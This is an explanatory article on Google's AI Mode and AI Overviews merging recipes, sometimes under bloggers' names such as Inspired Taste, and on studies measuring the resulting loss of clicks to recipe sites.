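# Google's 2026 changes to AI Mode recipe results after complaints from recipe bloggers

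## How Google answers a recipe search and how recipe sites earn money

On 4 March 2026 Google changed how AI Mode, its conversational search, handles requests for meal ideas. A person who typed "easy dinners for two" could now tap a dish in the answer to see a short overview and links to recipe sites. Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, presented the change as a response to feedback, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates AI Recipe Results To Send More Traffic*. Recipe bloggers had complained that Google's AI merged their recipes into untested ones, sometimes under the bloggers' own brand names, and kept readers from visiting their sites.

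### One search in three displays

When a cook searches Google for "lemon chicken thighs", the ordinary results page lists links to web pages. For a dish, Google can also add a recipe carousel, a row of cards that each link to one recipe page and show a photo and details such as the creator's name and the rating. The cards don't contain enough information to cook from, so the cook compares a few, picks one and leaves Google for the recipe site.

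Google may also place an AI Overview on the same page. This summary, written by a language model, often appears above the ordinary links and pushes them further down. In *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners that it has since replaced, Google described Overviews as a way to get the gist of a complicated question. It said they appear only when its systems determine that they add something to classic search.

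AI Mode does not show a results list. According to *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026), it has its own tab beside Images, Videos and Shopping, answers in prose with links, and takes follow-up questions in the same session. For a chicken search, it can generate a full recipe with ingredients, quantities and steps, so the cook doesn't need to open a recipe site.

A cook can now move from an AI Overview to AI Mode without deciding to. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that since May 2026 a follow-up box has appeared directly below the AI Overview, and that a question typed there ("can I use breasts instead?") opens a conversation in AI Mode.

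### How AI Mode composes an answer

In its current guide for site owners, Google names two techniques behind its AI answers. One is query fan-out, in which the model turns the user's question into a set of related searches and runs them at the same time. Google's example is a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. For the chicken, the extra searches might cover oven temperature, marinades and how to crisp the skin. Nick Fox, the Google senior vice president in charge of search, has spoken of tens, hundreds or even thousands of sub-queries for a single request, according to Rijo.

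The other technique is retrieval-augmented generation, which Google also calls grounding. Google's ranking systems retrieve relevant pages from the Search index, its stored record of the web. The AI systems then review the information on those pages, write a response, and show citations, which are clickable links to pages that support it. Search Engine Journal reported that Nikola Todorovic, a Google search director, described the same sequence on a company podcast, in which Google splits the question, retrieves results for each part, and combines them into one answer.

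Outsiders disagree about which pages the system retrieves. Experiments in 2025 by the search agency DEJAN suggested that it uses FastSearch, a retrieval layer that is faster than full Google Search but returns lower-quality results. Rijo notes that Google has not confirmed this. If DEJAN is right, a recipe's rank in the ordinary results is a poor predictor of whether an AI answer uses it.

Combining pages is riskier for recipes than for a subject like weeds, where a gardener can use one page's herbicide and another's advice on mowing with little harm. The right amount of baking powder in a cake depends on its flour, tin and oven time, and Google does not say in its description that the system must take quantities and steps from a single page. The system can therefore produce a synthesized recipe, which critics call a "Frankenstein recipe", even when it is working normally. The citations also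 don't establish where each line came from. Google describes them as links that support the response, and it explained in its earlier guide that its models look for further supporting pages while they generate the text, so a link beside a recipe is weaker evidence of authorship than a byline.

The model that writes AI Mode's answers also changes. Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in May 2026, but Rijo found that people who tested AI Mode in August believed most users were getting a lighter version. Google's documentation doesn't name a default. A screenshot of a bad recipe is therefore good evidence of what AI Mode produced that day, but weaker evidence of what it produced the following month.

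### AI Mode in late 2026

Google opened AI Mode in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States. By May 2026 it had more than one billion monthly users, and queries were more than doubling every quarter, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*. AI Overviews reached over 2.5 billion people a month in June, according to a Google figure cited in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

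Monthly user figures make AI Mode look much larger than search figures do, because one visit in a month is enough to count. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reported that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October, based on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic. That share covers all subjects, and the share among recipe searches could be higher or lower. Still, it suggests that a remedy confined to AI Mode would leave most Google searches unchanged.

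The growth is coming through AI Overviews, as Goodwin's title indicates, and Google keeps making the two products more alike. In August it began to bring AI Mode's custom visual layouts into Overviews (Southern, 2026, *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*). After Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call, the search consultant Marie Haynes argued that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search are becoming one product (Haynes, 2026, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*). They are still separate for now, and Google has warned that Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, so the same recipe question can bring different text and links in each.

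### The markup on a recipe page

The details on a recipe card usually come from the recipe site, which adds structured data to its pages. Structured data is code in a standard format that labels each part of a page for search engines. Most of the labels come from schema.org, a shared vocabulary.

Google's *Recipe (Recipe, HowTo, ItemList) structured data* includes a sample for a non-alcoholic piña colada. Its fields give the author as Mary Stone, the average rating as 5 from 18 ratings, and the cook time as "PT2M", the standard code for two minutes. Each of the three ingredients and three steps has its own entry. With fields like these, Google can show a creator's name, a star rating or a cook time under a link without guessing them from the text. Google requires only the dish's name and a photo, and it does not promise to display any of the information.

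Sites had a reason to do this work, since a result with a photo and stars stands out from a bare link. When Google first supported recipe markup, the enriched results included ratings, preparation time and a picture, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Adds Recipes To Rich Snippet Markup*. In June 2026 Google put recipe links with similar details (creator names, ratings and ingredient counts) at the top of AI Mode's answers, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Puts Recipe Links At Top Of AI Mode Responses*.

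A site that fills in every field of the markup gives Google the whole recipe in machine-readable form, and Google asks sites to put only the cooking instructions in the step fields. A blogger who deleted the markup could lose the stars in ordinary results and still find the recipe in an AI answer, because Google states that its AI features do not require structured data. A page qualifies for those features if Google has indexed it and can show it with a snippet, unless the site has opted out through a Google setting.

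### Free recipes in return for visits

Recipe sites are typically free to read and make most of their money from advertising, so they earn when somebody opens a page. They let Google copy and index their recipes, and Google presents that content with links that bring them visitors, though no contract sets this out. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, described the same arrangement for web publishers in general. In its January 2026 consultation paper, *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA concluded that publishers have no realistic option but to let Google's crawler, the program that collects pages, access their content. By the CMA's figures, Google supplied 37% of online referrals to a set of news and press publishers, more than all other third-party sources combined, but this does not cover recipe sites.

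Two measures track how the exchange is going. An impression is one appearance of a link to the site in Google's results. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. So, for the part of a site's income that comes through Google:

*advertising income = impressions × click-through rate × income per visit*

A site's income can fall even when Google shows its links as often as before. For example, a hypothetical site with 100,000 impressions a month and a click-through rate of 4% gets 4,000 visits, and at three cents a visit it earns $120. If the click-through rate falls to 2%, the site earns $60. Google includes appearances in AI answers in the overall search figures it gives site owners, and it now also offers a separate report on AI features.

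Income per visit could rise even as visits fall. Google said in its earlier guide that people who click from a results page with an AI Overview are more likely to spend longer on the site, and visitors who stay longer may well see more advertisements. In the example, though, each remaining visit would have to earn twice as much to make up for the lost ones, and the guide gives no figure for how much longer people stay.

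A zero-click search is one that ends without a visit to any outside site. Such searches predate AI Mode. *Googles AI Mode* (2025), a briefing by Silverchair, a company that runs websites for scholarly publishers, reports that nearly 60% of searches end without a click and links to a 2024 study by the research firm SparkToro. Many of these searches, such as one for the number of grams in an ounce of butter, would not have brought a recipe site a reader anyway.

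A recipe site loses more to a full AI recipe than a news publisher loses to a summary. A news summary leaves out quotations, background and further details. Many readers will be satisfied with it, but those who want more have a reason to click. A cook who has the ingredients, quantities and steps can start cooking without visiting the site. The site still offers photographs, an explanation of why the method works, readers' comments and the assurance that somebody has made the dish. All of these are valuable, especially the last, but an AI recipe that looks finished gives cooks little hint that they are missing, and so little reason to click. The site has still paid for the testing and photography, and it has no visitor to show an advertisement to.

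A short AI overview of a dish does less harm to recipe sites than a full AI-written recipe, because the cook still needs a recipe. The harm depends less on the length of the AI text than on whether someone could cook from it.

### Meal ideas, dishes and brand names

How much a site could lose also depends on what the cook typed. "Easy dinners for two" is a meal-idea query, typed by a cook who hasn't chosen a dish. "Lemon chicken thighs" is an unbranded query, which names a dish but no site. "Inspired taste pork loin" is a branded query, which names the recipe site Inspired Taste, and the cook presumably wants that site's version.

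People searching for meal ideas still have to choose a dish before they need quantities, so tappable dishes and links suit these searches, which is where Google's March update started. When someone searches for a dish without naming a site, a full AI recipe competes directly with every site that has published that dish. These searches are also how sites reach readers who have never heard of them. Someone who names a site in the search has already chosen it. If AI Mode responds with a synthesized recipe under that site's name, the site can lose the visit and be blamed if the dish turns out badly.

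Recipe carousels in AI Mode were supposedly limited to branded queries, according to *Google AI Mode Showing Recipe Carousels For Unbranded Queries* (Schwartz, 2026). In early December 2026, nine months after the March update, Adam Gallagher of Inspired Taste noticed them on unbranded queries in both AI Mode and AI Overviews. Schwartz reproduced the AI Mode result by searching for a butter sandwich recipe and judged that it was live and not just a test.

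## How AI Mode rewrote a key lime pie recipe and credited it to Inspired Taste

Adam and Joanne Gallagher have run Inspired Taste for more than 15 years. On 11 February 2026, three weeks before Google's March update, they published a video in which they made one key lime pie from their own recipe and another from a recipe that AI Mode had presented as theirs. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, described both ingredient lists.

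| Ingredient | Inspired Taste's recipe | AI Mode's version |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened condensed milk | One can | Two cans |
| Egg yolks | Five | Five |
| Lime juice | Yes | Yes, but less |
| Cream | Yes | None |
| Lime zest | Yes | None |
| Sugar | Yes | None |

The cooking times also differed. The missing cream is the most telling change, because the Gallaghers believe it sets their pie apart from other key lime pies.

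Other key lime pie recipes also use two cans of condensed milk. Sally's *Key Lime Pie Recipe*, on Sally's Baking Addiction, calls for two cans, four yolks and a full cup of lime juice. SugarHero's *Key Lime Pie* uses the same amounts of milk and juice with six yolks. AI Mode's version also had two cans, but less juice than the Gallaghers use with one, so each can got less than half as much juice as in the Gallaghers' pie. Lime juice makes the filling tart and its acid helps thicken the milk, so AI Mode's filling was probably less tart and perhaps softer.

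### One pie, judged by its authors

The Gallaghers searched many times before choosing a recipe to bake, and they say nearly every search returned a different one. Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, had already received another version in January while trying Personal Intelligence, a Google feature that tailors answers to a user's own history. Gabe often visited Inspired Taste, and when he asked for a key lime pie recipe, Google credited its answer to that site, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Personal Intelligence Creates AI Frankenstein Recipes* (2026). Adam Gallagher checked the recipe and found three yolks instead of five, too little lime juice, no cream and the wrong baking time. The answer had apparently also presented the three yolks as a secret from Inspired Taste's readers, but Gallagher said they had never suggested this.

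This variation makes the problem hard to report, because a blogger can't send Google the address of a faulty page, and the next person to search may get a different error or none.

The ingredient lists alone are good evidence of false attribution. Gabe's result strengthens that evidence, since he got a wrong pie under the same name independently of the Gallaghers. The video is much weaker evidence about quality, because the Gallaghers knew which pie was theirs, had an obvious stake in the result, and reported only that they "definitely preferred ours". When Gabe asked about the taste and texture of the other pie, they replied that the bigger picture mattered more.

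A blind tasting would have been more convincing. In 2022 the food site Tasty compared a chocolate cake recipe from GPT-3, an early language model, with a food writer's recipe. The AI cake baked well, but the writer's cake won the blind tasting, Michigan Public (2024) reported. One cake from a very old model is weak evidence about AI Mode in 2026, but it shows that an AI recipe can work and still be worse than a professional's.

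The Gallaghers also chose which AI recipe to bake. They said they had been tempted to pick one that would end in disaster, but settled on one that would produce something edible. Their pie was therefore not as bad as the worst recipes they found, but we can't judge from one hand-picked dish how often AI Mode's recipes fail.

### How merging breaks a recipe

Suppose AI Mode finds two good key lime pie recipes. One uses a single can of condensed milk and half a cup of juice, and the other doubles both. The model has to write one ingredient list from both. If it takes the milk from the larger recipe and the juice from the smaller, the pie has a quarter of a cup of juice per can, half of what either cook intended. The baking time can also be wrong, because a time that suits the small filling may leave the large one underdone in the middle.

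Every number in that hypothetical recipe comes from a cook who tested it, but nobody tests the combination before Google shows it to a reader. PPC Land reported that Joanne Gallagher gave a similar explanation on NBC News in December 2025, saying that AI systems join Inspired Taste's ingredients to another publisher's directions. This explanation is plausible for the key lime pie, but the ingredient lists alone can't establish which pages AI Mode combined.

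The timing problem is clearer in a Christmas cake recipe by Eb Gargano, who runs the site Easy Peasy Foodie. The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that an AI-generated version in Google's results would have had people baking a 6-inch cake for three to four hours at 160°C. Gargano's own recipe, *Small Round Christmas Cake (6 Inch Tin)*, gives 35 to 45 minutes at the same temperature, so the AI version's baking time was between four and nearly seven times as long. "You'd end up with charcoal!" Gargano said, as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google and AI slop are ruining Thanksgiving for food bloggers*.

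Three hours is the right time for another of her cakes. Easy Peasy Foodie's *Easy Peasy Traditional Christmas Cake* fills an 8-inch tin and has more than three times as much butter, sugar and flour as the small one. It bakes at 165°C for an hour, then at 150°C, with a paper cover for the third hour. Google's AI may have wrongly attached a time like this to the smaller cake, or it may have used somebody else's recipe, since a deep 6-inch fruit cake in a cooler oven can take much longer than Gargano's shallow one.

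A reader once asked Gargano how long to bake the 8-inch cake with half the ingredients. She said she hadn't tried it, but guessed an hour and three quarters and advised checking after an hour and a half. She had to guess even though halving a recipe is a much smaller change than merging several.

In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, Kvapil and Fajčík (2025) generated 20 recipes with Mixtral, an older language model, and compared each with 18 recipes from the web. All but eight of the 247 ingredients had an exact match in at least one of the published recipes, and further searches found recipes with the other eight. It took about five published recipes to cover nearly every ingredient in a generated one. About 8% of the recipe steps had no exact match, compared with 3% of the ingredients.

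These results are consistent with the bloggers' description of a recipe assembled from parts, but they don't prove it, because a person's chilli also shares ingredients with other people's chillies. Kvapil and Fajčík matched ingredients but not their proportions, which were what went wrong in the key lime pie. They also selected the best of five attempts at each dish, partly by counting faulty instructions, so their sample can't show how often a generated recipe fails.

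### Wrong recipes, false credit and accurate copies

The Christmas cake recipe would be bad no matter whose name was on it. A cook who follows it wastes the ingredients and an afternoon. If the recipe has no brand name on it, the cook may blame Google, the oven or their own baking.

When a recipe carries a site's name, as AI Mode's key lime pie did, cooks can blame the site for a bad result. The Gallaghers also complained that Google showed their photographs beside such recipes, so cooks would see a dish that the instructions couldn't produce. Search Engine Roundtable treated this damage to a blogger's reputation as separate from the loss of visits.

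Some readers may already have had this experience. Adam Gallagher told NPR in Iowa Public Radio's *Adam Gallagher of food blog Inspired Taste discusses the dangers of AI-recipe slop* (2026) that after the Gallaghers warned their audience about AI recipes, many people replied that a recipe had recently failed and that AI could be the reason. This is weak evidence, because the readers were guessing at the cause and recipes fail for many reasons. Gallagher's example of false branding in the interview was a hummus recipe from ChatGPT, so the problem isn't limited to Google.

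Links may do little to correct false credit, because a cook who believes that Inspired Taste wrote the recipe has little reason to click and check. In Gabe's case, Gallagher saw no link to Inspired Taste in the screenshot, while Gabe said that the answer did contain links to the source. Links are also sometimes wrong or missing. In December 2025, Adam Gallagher complained to Google's Nick Fox that branded searches returned error-filled recipes with missing or incorrect citations, PPC Land reported. The following March, Inspired Taste said that AI Mode cited only third-party sites and never its own recipe page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Recipe Widget Sucks Searchers Into AI Frankenstein Recipes* (2026).

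Karen Tedesco, who writes the blog Familystyle Food, searched AI Mode for "Italian meatballs" and got a recipe synthesized from hers and nine other sources, including a Washington Post recipe for Greek meatballs, according to Landymore, in *Google's AI Summaries Are Destroying the Lives of Recipe Developers*. This recipe was openly a mixture, and the complaint wasn't that AI Mode had passed it off as Tedesco's own, so it was fairer to her reputation than the key lime pie was to the Gallaghers'. It does little for the cook, though, because even links to all ten sources wouldn't show that the breadcrumbs from one suit the meat from another. A cook who wanted a tested recipe would still have to open the links and choose one.

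An accurate copy also creates a problem, because a cook can make a good dinner from it without visiting Inspired Taste. In late 2025 the Gallaghers searched Google for their chicken and dumplings and found a complete AI recipe above the links. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that it had the same quantities and cooking times as theirs, and even the same tips about dropping the dumplings from a spoon.

Better accuracy would help cooks and protect bloggers' reputations, but it could further reduce visits to recipe sites. The Gallaghers said in February that even a completely accurate recipe with their name and a small link would compete with them unfairly. They are right that accuracy doesn't resolve the complaint about visits, although cooks have much less reason to complain when the recipe works.

 

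### What studies of AI answers have measured

The best figures on citations are for AI Overviews. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, across 19 categories that included food and drink. They split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. For 4.1% of claims, a page contradicted or conflicted with the claim, and for the other 7.0%, the text they could retrieve didn't address it.

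An error rate of a few percent matters more in a recipe than in most answers, because a recipe contains many claims and the cook relies on nearly all of them. If a recipe had 20 quantities, times and instructions, each with an independent 4.1% chance of conflicting with its source, the chance of at least one conflict would be 1 − 0.959²⁰, or about 57%. The true figure for recipes could be well below that, since errors probably cluster in particular answers and the 4.1% covers every subject, not just recipes. Many conflicts, such as a little too much parsley, would also be harmless.

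Applying this research to merged recipes raises a more basic problem. Xu and colleagues tested whether claims matched their sources, and every line of a merged recipe can pass that test. The hypothetical pie with milk from one page and juice from another would score perfectly, because checking each line separately can't detect a fault in how the two lines combine.

Xu and colleagues also found little relationship between the quality of the cited sources and whether the claims matched them. If that holds for recipes, Google couldn't fix the errors just by citing better recipe sites. Nearly 30% of the cited domains didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. This fits DEJAN's suggestion that Google's AI answers use a different retrieval system, but doesn't prove it.

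A direct test of AI Mode's recipes would need a random sample of dishes, several answers for each, and cooks who made the food without knowing where the recipes came from. This would be slower and more expensive than checking citations, but it would measure how well the recipes work, which the Gallaghers' video could only illustrate.

### Food safety

An error in an AI recipe can make people ill if it leaves chicken undercooked. Haven Bailey, a food safety specialist at Alabama Extension, said in the NBC segment that an AI recipe could give an incorrect temperature for cooked chicken. Merging two safe recipes can also create a risk, because a cooking time for thin, boneless pieces may be too short for thick ones on the bone. A cook with a meat thermometer can catch the mistake if the recipe gives the right temperature or the cook already knows it.

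Leaving out a warning can be as dangerous as getting a number wrong. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of AI Overviews on medical questions, cites an earlier audit which found that the vast majority of answers about baby care and pregnancy omitted basic medical safeguards. Recipes also depend on short warnings that a summary could drop, such as an instruction to check the thickest part of the meat.

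Bailey was describing a possibility. In the NBC segment, one home cook got "a little, slimy, crunchy sugar thing", and a chicken and potato dish was beyond saving. PPC Land reported no illness from either. It cited about 1.35 million Salmonella infections a year in the United States, but that figure covers infections from all causes and doesn't measure the risk from AI recipes. The documented harm in these cases is wasted food. Illness remains a reasonable concern, though there is no confirmed case.

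Google defended AI Overviews as a "helpful starting point to learn about a dish" in a statement to Bloomberg that Futurism quoted. That description suits a paragraph on where a dish comes from, but it is a poor one for an answer that gives quantities and an oven time, because a cook can reasonably take those as instructions.

The best-known piece of bad cooking advice from Google's AI is the suggestion in May 2024 to put glue on pizza. It came from AI Overviews, ten months before AI Mode launched, and Landymore traces it to a joke on Reddit. The system had repeated one bad source, whereas a merged recipe can be wrong even when all of its sources are good. Filtering out jokes would have prevented the glue suggestion, but not the omission of cream from the Gallaghers' pie recipe.

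## How much traffic recipe sites lost, and how much of it AI answers explain

Shortly before Thanksgiving 2025, 22 independent food creators told Bloomberg that AI recipes were damaging their businesses, Tangermann reports in *Thanksgiving Dinner Headed for Tragedy as Disastrous AI Recipes Devour Internet*. Many food creators said their Google traffic had fallen by 30% to 80%, according to Search Engine Land's account of the Bloomberg story.

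Carrie Forrest of Clean Eating Kitchen said she had lost 80% of her traffic and revenue in two years and had laid off her team. Eb Gargano of Easy Peasy Foodie reported a 40% fall in traffic from the year before, although accounts differ on whether she meant her whole site or one turkey recipe. Adam Gallagher said the click-through rate on Inspired Taste's cocktail recipes had dropped 30%, and the site's impressions had risen while its visits fell. Traffic held steady at Sip and Feast and at Familystyle Food.

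Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because Forrest's covers two years and includes income, Gargano's covers one year, and Gallagher's is a rate rather than a count of visits. The bloggers are also partly self-selected, since a blogger who has lost most of her readers has more reason to talk to a reporter about AI than one whose traffic is flat.

One estimate of the loss across all food sites is much lower. Bjork Ostrom, who hosts a podcast for food bloggers, quoted an article that put the industry-wide fall in search traffic for food and cooking at 15%, in Food Blogger Pro's *Reinventing a Food Blog After an 80% Traffic Drop*, recorded in early 2026. He attributed a lot of the fall to AI Overviews, but thought the damage across food sites was less drastic than people believed. He didn't explain how the article arrived at 15%, so it is only a rough benchmark. If it is close to right,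 the typical recipe site lost far less than the ones in the news.

### What a lower click-through rate costs

A site's income can fall by less than its click-through rate if its recipes get more impressions. Suppose a site's cocktail recipes get 100,000 impressions at a click-through rate of 10%, and the site earns $30 per 1,000 visits. It gets 10,000 visits and earns $300. If the rate falls by 30%, to 7%, while impressions rise to 120,000, it gets 8,400 visits and earns $252, which is 16% less. Without the extra impressions, it would have earned $210, or 30% less.

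Advertising revenue of $30 per 1,000 visits is plausible. Clean Eating Kitchen earned $20,000 to $30,000 a month from advertising when it had nearly a million monthly page views, as Bauman (2026) reported in *How Carrie Forrest Is Rebuilding After Losing 80% of Her Traffic*. That is about $20 to $30 per 1,000 page views, and a visitor who opens more than one page earns the site more.

Impressions can also rise without more people visiting the site. Google counts appearances in AI answers as impressions, so a link in an AI Overview that nobody clicks adds to the count and lowers the click-through rate.

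The impression counts were also wrong for almost a year. Google's *Data anomalies in Search Console*, a page about the tool that shows site owners their search figures, lists a logging error that affected them from 13 May 2025 until 27 April 2026. The error made Google report too many impressions, according to Search Engine Land's *Google is fixing a Search Console bug that inflated impression counts*, so click-through rates looked too low. It didn't affect clicks.

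Gallagher gave his 30% figure six months after the error began. If he was comparing autumn 2025 with a period before May, the error may account for some of the fall. But it would have had to inflate impressions by 43% to account for all of it, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Fixed The 50 Week Data Logging Issue* reports that Glenn Gabe saw no change in impressions after the repair across the accounts he checked. Gallagher can't recalculate the rate because Google won't correct the old data. The fall in visits is more reliable evidence, and visits determine a site's income.

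### Clean Eating Kitchen's lost million

Forrest has given the most detailed account of lost traffic, and it shows how hard it is to separate the effect of AI answers from that of other changes. Her site grew from a few hundred thousand monthly page views to nearly a million between 2022 and 2024, but by early 2026 it was getting between 100,000 and 200,000. She told Food Blogger Pro that 2023 was her best year, and that traffic began to wobble in early 2024 and dropped that summer.

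Google added AI Overviews to ordinary search in the United States in May 2024, so they may have contributed to the summer drop. AI Mode can't have caused the drop because it didn't launch until March 2025. The fluctuation in early 2024 came before either product was part of ordinary search.

Some of the pages on which Forrest lost visitors weren't recipes. In 2023 she published almost every day, choosing topics by what people typed into Google, and many of the articles were short how-tos on subjects such as freezing sweet potatoes or cutting a banana. She said that an AI Overview now answers every one of those searches. That is strong anecdotal evidence that AI Overviews reduced her traffic, but a couple of sentences can completely replace a page on cutting a banana, which isn't true of a cake recipe. Forrest thought her recipes were vulnerable too, because they are simple.

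Forrest's 80% drop is measured from a peak that included traffic from web stories, a format Google once promoted in its results and later dropped. Web stories were sets of picture slides, similar to Instagram stories, and Forrest made about 400 of them. Bauman reported that they brought her hundreds of thousands of page views a month for two to three years, then largely lost their place in Google by around 2023. Losing them could account for a substantial part of the fall from a million. The dates don't fit neatly, because Forrest said her traffic was strong until 2024, but she was speaking from memory.

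In a previous interview with Ostrom, Forrest had described recovering from an earlier 60% fall in traffic that followed a core update, one of Google's broad revisions to how it ranks pages. That fall came years before AI Overviews, so ranking changes alone can remove more than half of a recipe site's traffic.

The effect on her business is much clearer than the cause. By May 2026 her monthly advertising income had fallen to $4,000 to $5,000 on about 200,000 page views, Bauman reported. She had let go nearly all of the 13 or so subcontractors she once employed. Her income per 1,000 page views was $20 to $25, no higher than at the peak, so the remaining readers weren't worth more to advertisers than those she had lost.

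### Other reasons for recipe sites to lose visitors

Ranking changes hurt other bloggers besides Forrest. She says Google's "helpful content" update of September 2023 didn't hurt her site, but Metacast's *How to Rebuild Your Blog Traffic After Google's Helpful Content Update* (2025) lists an interview with two bloggers who suffered devastating losses after it. One of them, Nadia Shatila, runs the recipe site Simple And Fraiche. A two-year comparison that starts in late 2023 could therefore include some of that update's effects along with those of AI Overviews.

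Recipe sites also compete with websites that use AI to produce recipes in bulk. Defector described a tutorial called "How to Turn AI Images Into $546/Week", whose creator asks ChatGPT for dozens of Thanksgiving ideas and then uses another program to generate the recipes, text and photos. The process takes minutes, without anyone cooking the dishes. People promote such recipes on Facebook and Pinterest, where bloggers also look for readers. Search Engine Land reported that several bloggers had found their entire catalogues copied on AI-run sites, with reworded instructions and altered photos. Bloggers lose visits to these AI-made copies, and Google wouldn't restore those visits by changing its own AI answers.

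Advertising probably also plays a part. Cooks often have to scroll past several ads to reach the ingredients, and a site that is losing visits has a reason to add more. This makes an AI answer without pop-ups more attractive, so it is hard to say how much of the lost traffic is due to ads and how much to AI. Cooks who get dinner ideas from short videos on social media may never search for a recipe.

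Recipe sites can also lose visits when cooks move from Google to ChatGPT, even if Google's results page hasn't changed. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used household browsing records and found that people visited another site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The gap per question is probably wider, because one session can contain many questions.

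Other kinds of publishers have lost search traffic too. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025 across the thousands of sites that use Chartbeat, an analytics company. Chatbots provided less than 1% of page views, far too few to replace the loss. Gargano's 40% is close to that 34%, so it is weak evidence that recipe sites did worse than other publishers.

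Forrest's loss looks unusually large. Neowin reported that over two years, Chartbeat's small publishers lost 60% of their Google referrals, medium-sized ones 47% and large ones 22%. Clean Eating Kitchen was medium-sized at its peak, with about 33,000 page views a day. Estimates of the general decline depend heavily on which publishers are counted. Chartbeat's clients aren't a random sample, and Xu and colleagues give a median fall of only 10% for premium publishers in mid-2025.

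### Whether people still click

Google responded to the bloggers by saying that people still click through to real recipes. Three months earlier, its head of search, Liz Reid, had written in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that Google was still sending "billions of clicks to the web every day" and that people were searching more than ever.

Both statements can be true even if recipe sites have lost a large share of their visitors. People could "still click" after almost any fall in traffic, and a total for the whole web doesn't show how much recipe sites lost. Google records the impressions and clicks for every recipe page in its results, so it could have answered with a figure for recipes. Outside researchers don't have that data and have had to track what people do in their browsers.

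The best-known of these studies comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had let software record it throughout March 2025. They made 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

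A difference like this could arise even if AI Overviews had no effect. Google tends to show them for questions, and many people with a quick question don't want to visit a website anyway. Chapekis and colleagues therefore controlled for each query's length and form and for differences between people, and the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an Overview was present. They don't claim that the Overviews caused this, because no set of controls can capture everything a searcher wanted.

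Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" when Pew first published the results in 2025, PPC Land reported. The method does have a weakness, because the researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches. Some people may have seen an Overview that had since disappeared, or searched before one appeared. But random errors of that kind would usually make the two groups look more alike, so they are a poor explanation for such a large gap.

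### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly assigned who saw AI Overviews to avoid comparing different kinds of searches. They recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have clicked more just to please the researchers.

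| Searches | Clicks per search, Overviews shown | Clicks per search, Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The clicks in the table are to outside websites and exclude advertisements. When Google produced an Overview, showing it cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of zero-click searches from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved almost identically on pages without an Overview, where the extension changed nothing. This is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. In a revised version, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%.

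The whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. The first ordinary result had the largest drop, from 0.23 to 0.12 clicks per search, so a recipe site in that position would have lost about half of its clicks from those searches. This doesn't prove that moving an Overview down the page would restore the clicks, since Google may choose the lower position for searches in which people want websites anyway.

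The revision also separated searches by purpose. Informational searches, 71% of the total, lost 0.26 clicks each when an Overview appeared, PPC Land reported. The effect on navigational searches, which look for a particular site, was too small or too noisy to distinguish from zero. A search for "lemon chicken thighs" is probably informational, while "inspired taste pork loin" is closer to navigational. The experiment is therefore better evidence of lost visits from searches that don't name a site than from those that do.

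It also tested Reid's claim about higher-quality clicks. Time on the page, quick exits and returns to Google were about the same with and without AI Overviews. If Overviews mainly removed visits from people who would have left at once, the remaining visitors should have stayed longer. People in both groups also rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it almost identically.

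The experiment's main limitation for recipes is that it measured only desktop searches. Many cooks search on a phone, where an AI Overview can fill the screen before any ordinary link appears, so the loss of clicks could be larger there.

### A smaller effect on Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a much smaller effect when they looked at one website instead of individual searches. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but had not done so in Germany or France by the end of that year, when the study period ended. So they compared how search visits to English Wikipedia articles changed after May 2024 with how visits to the same articles in German and French changed. Using about half a million article pairs in each comparison, they estimated that Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's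 search traffic by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French.

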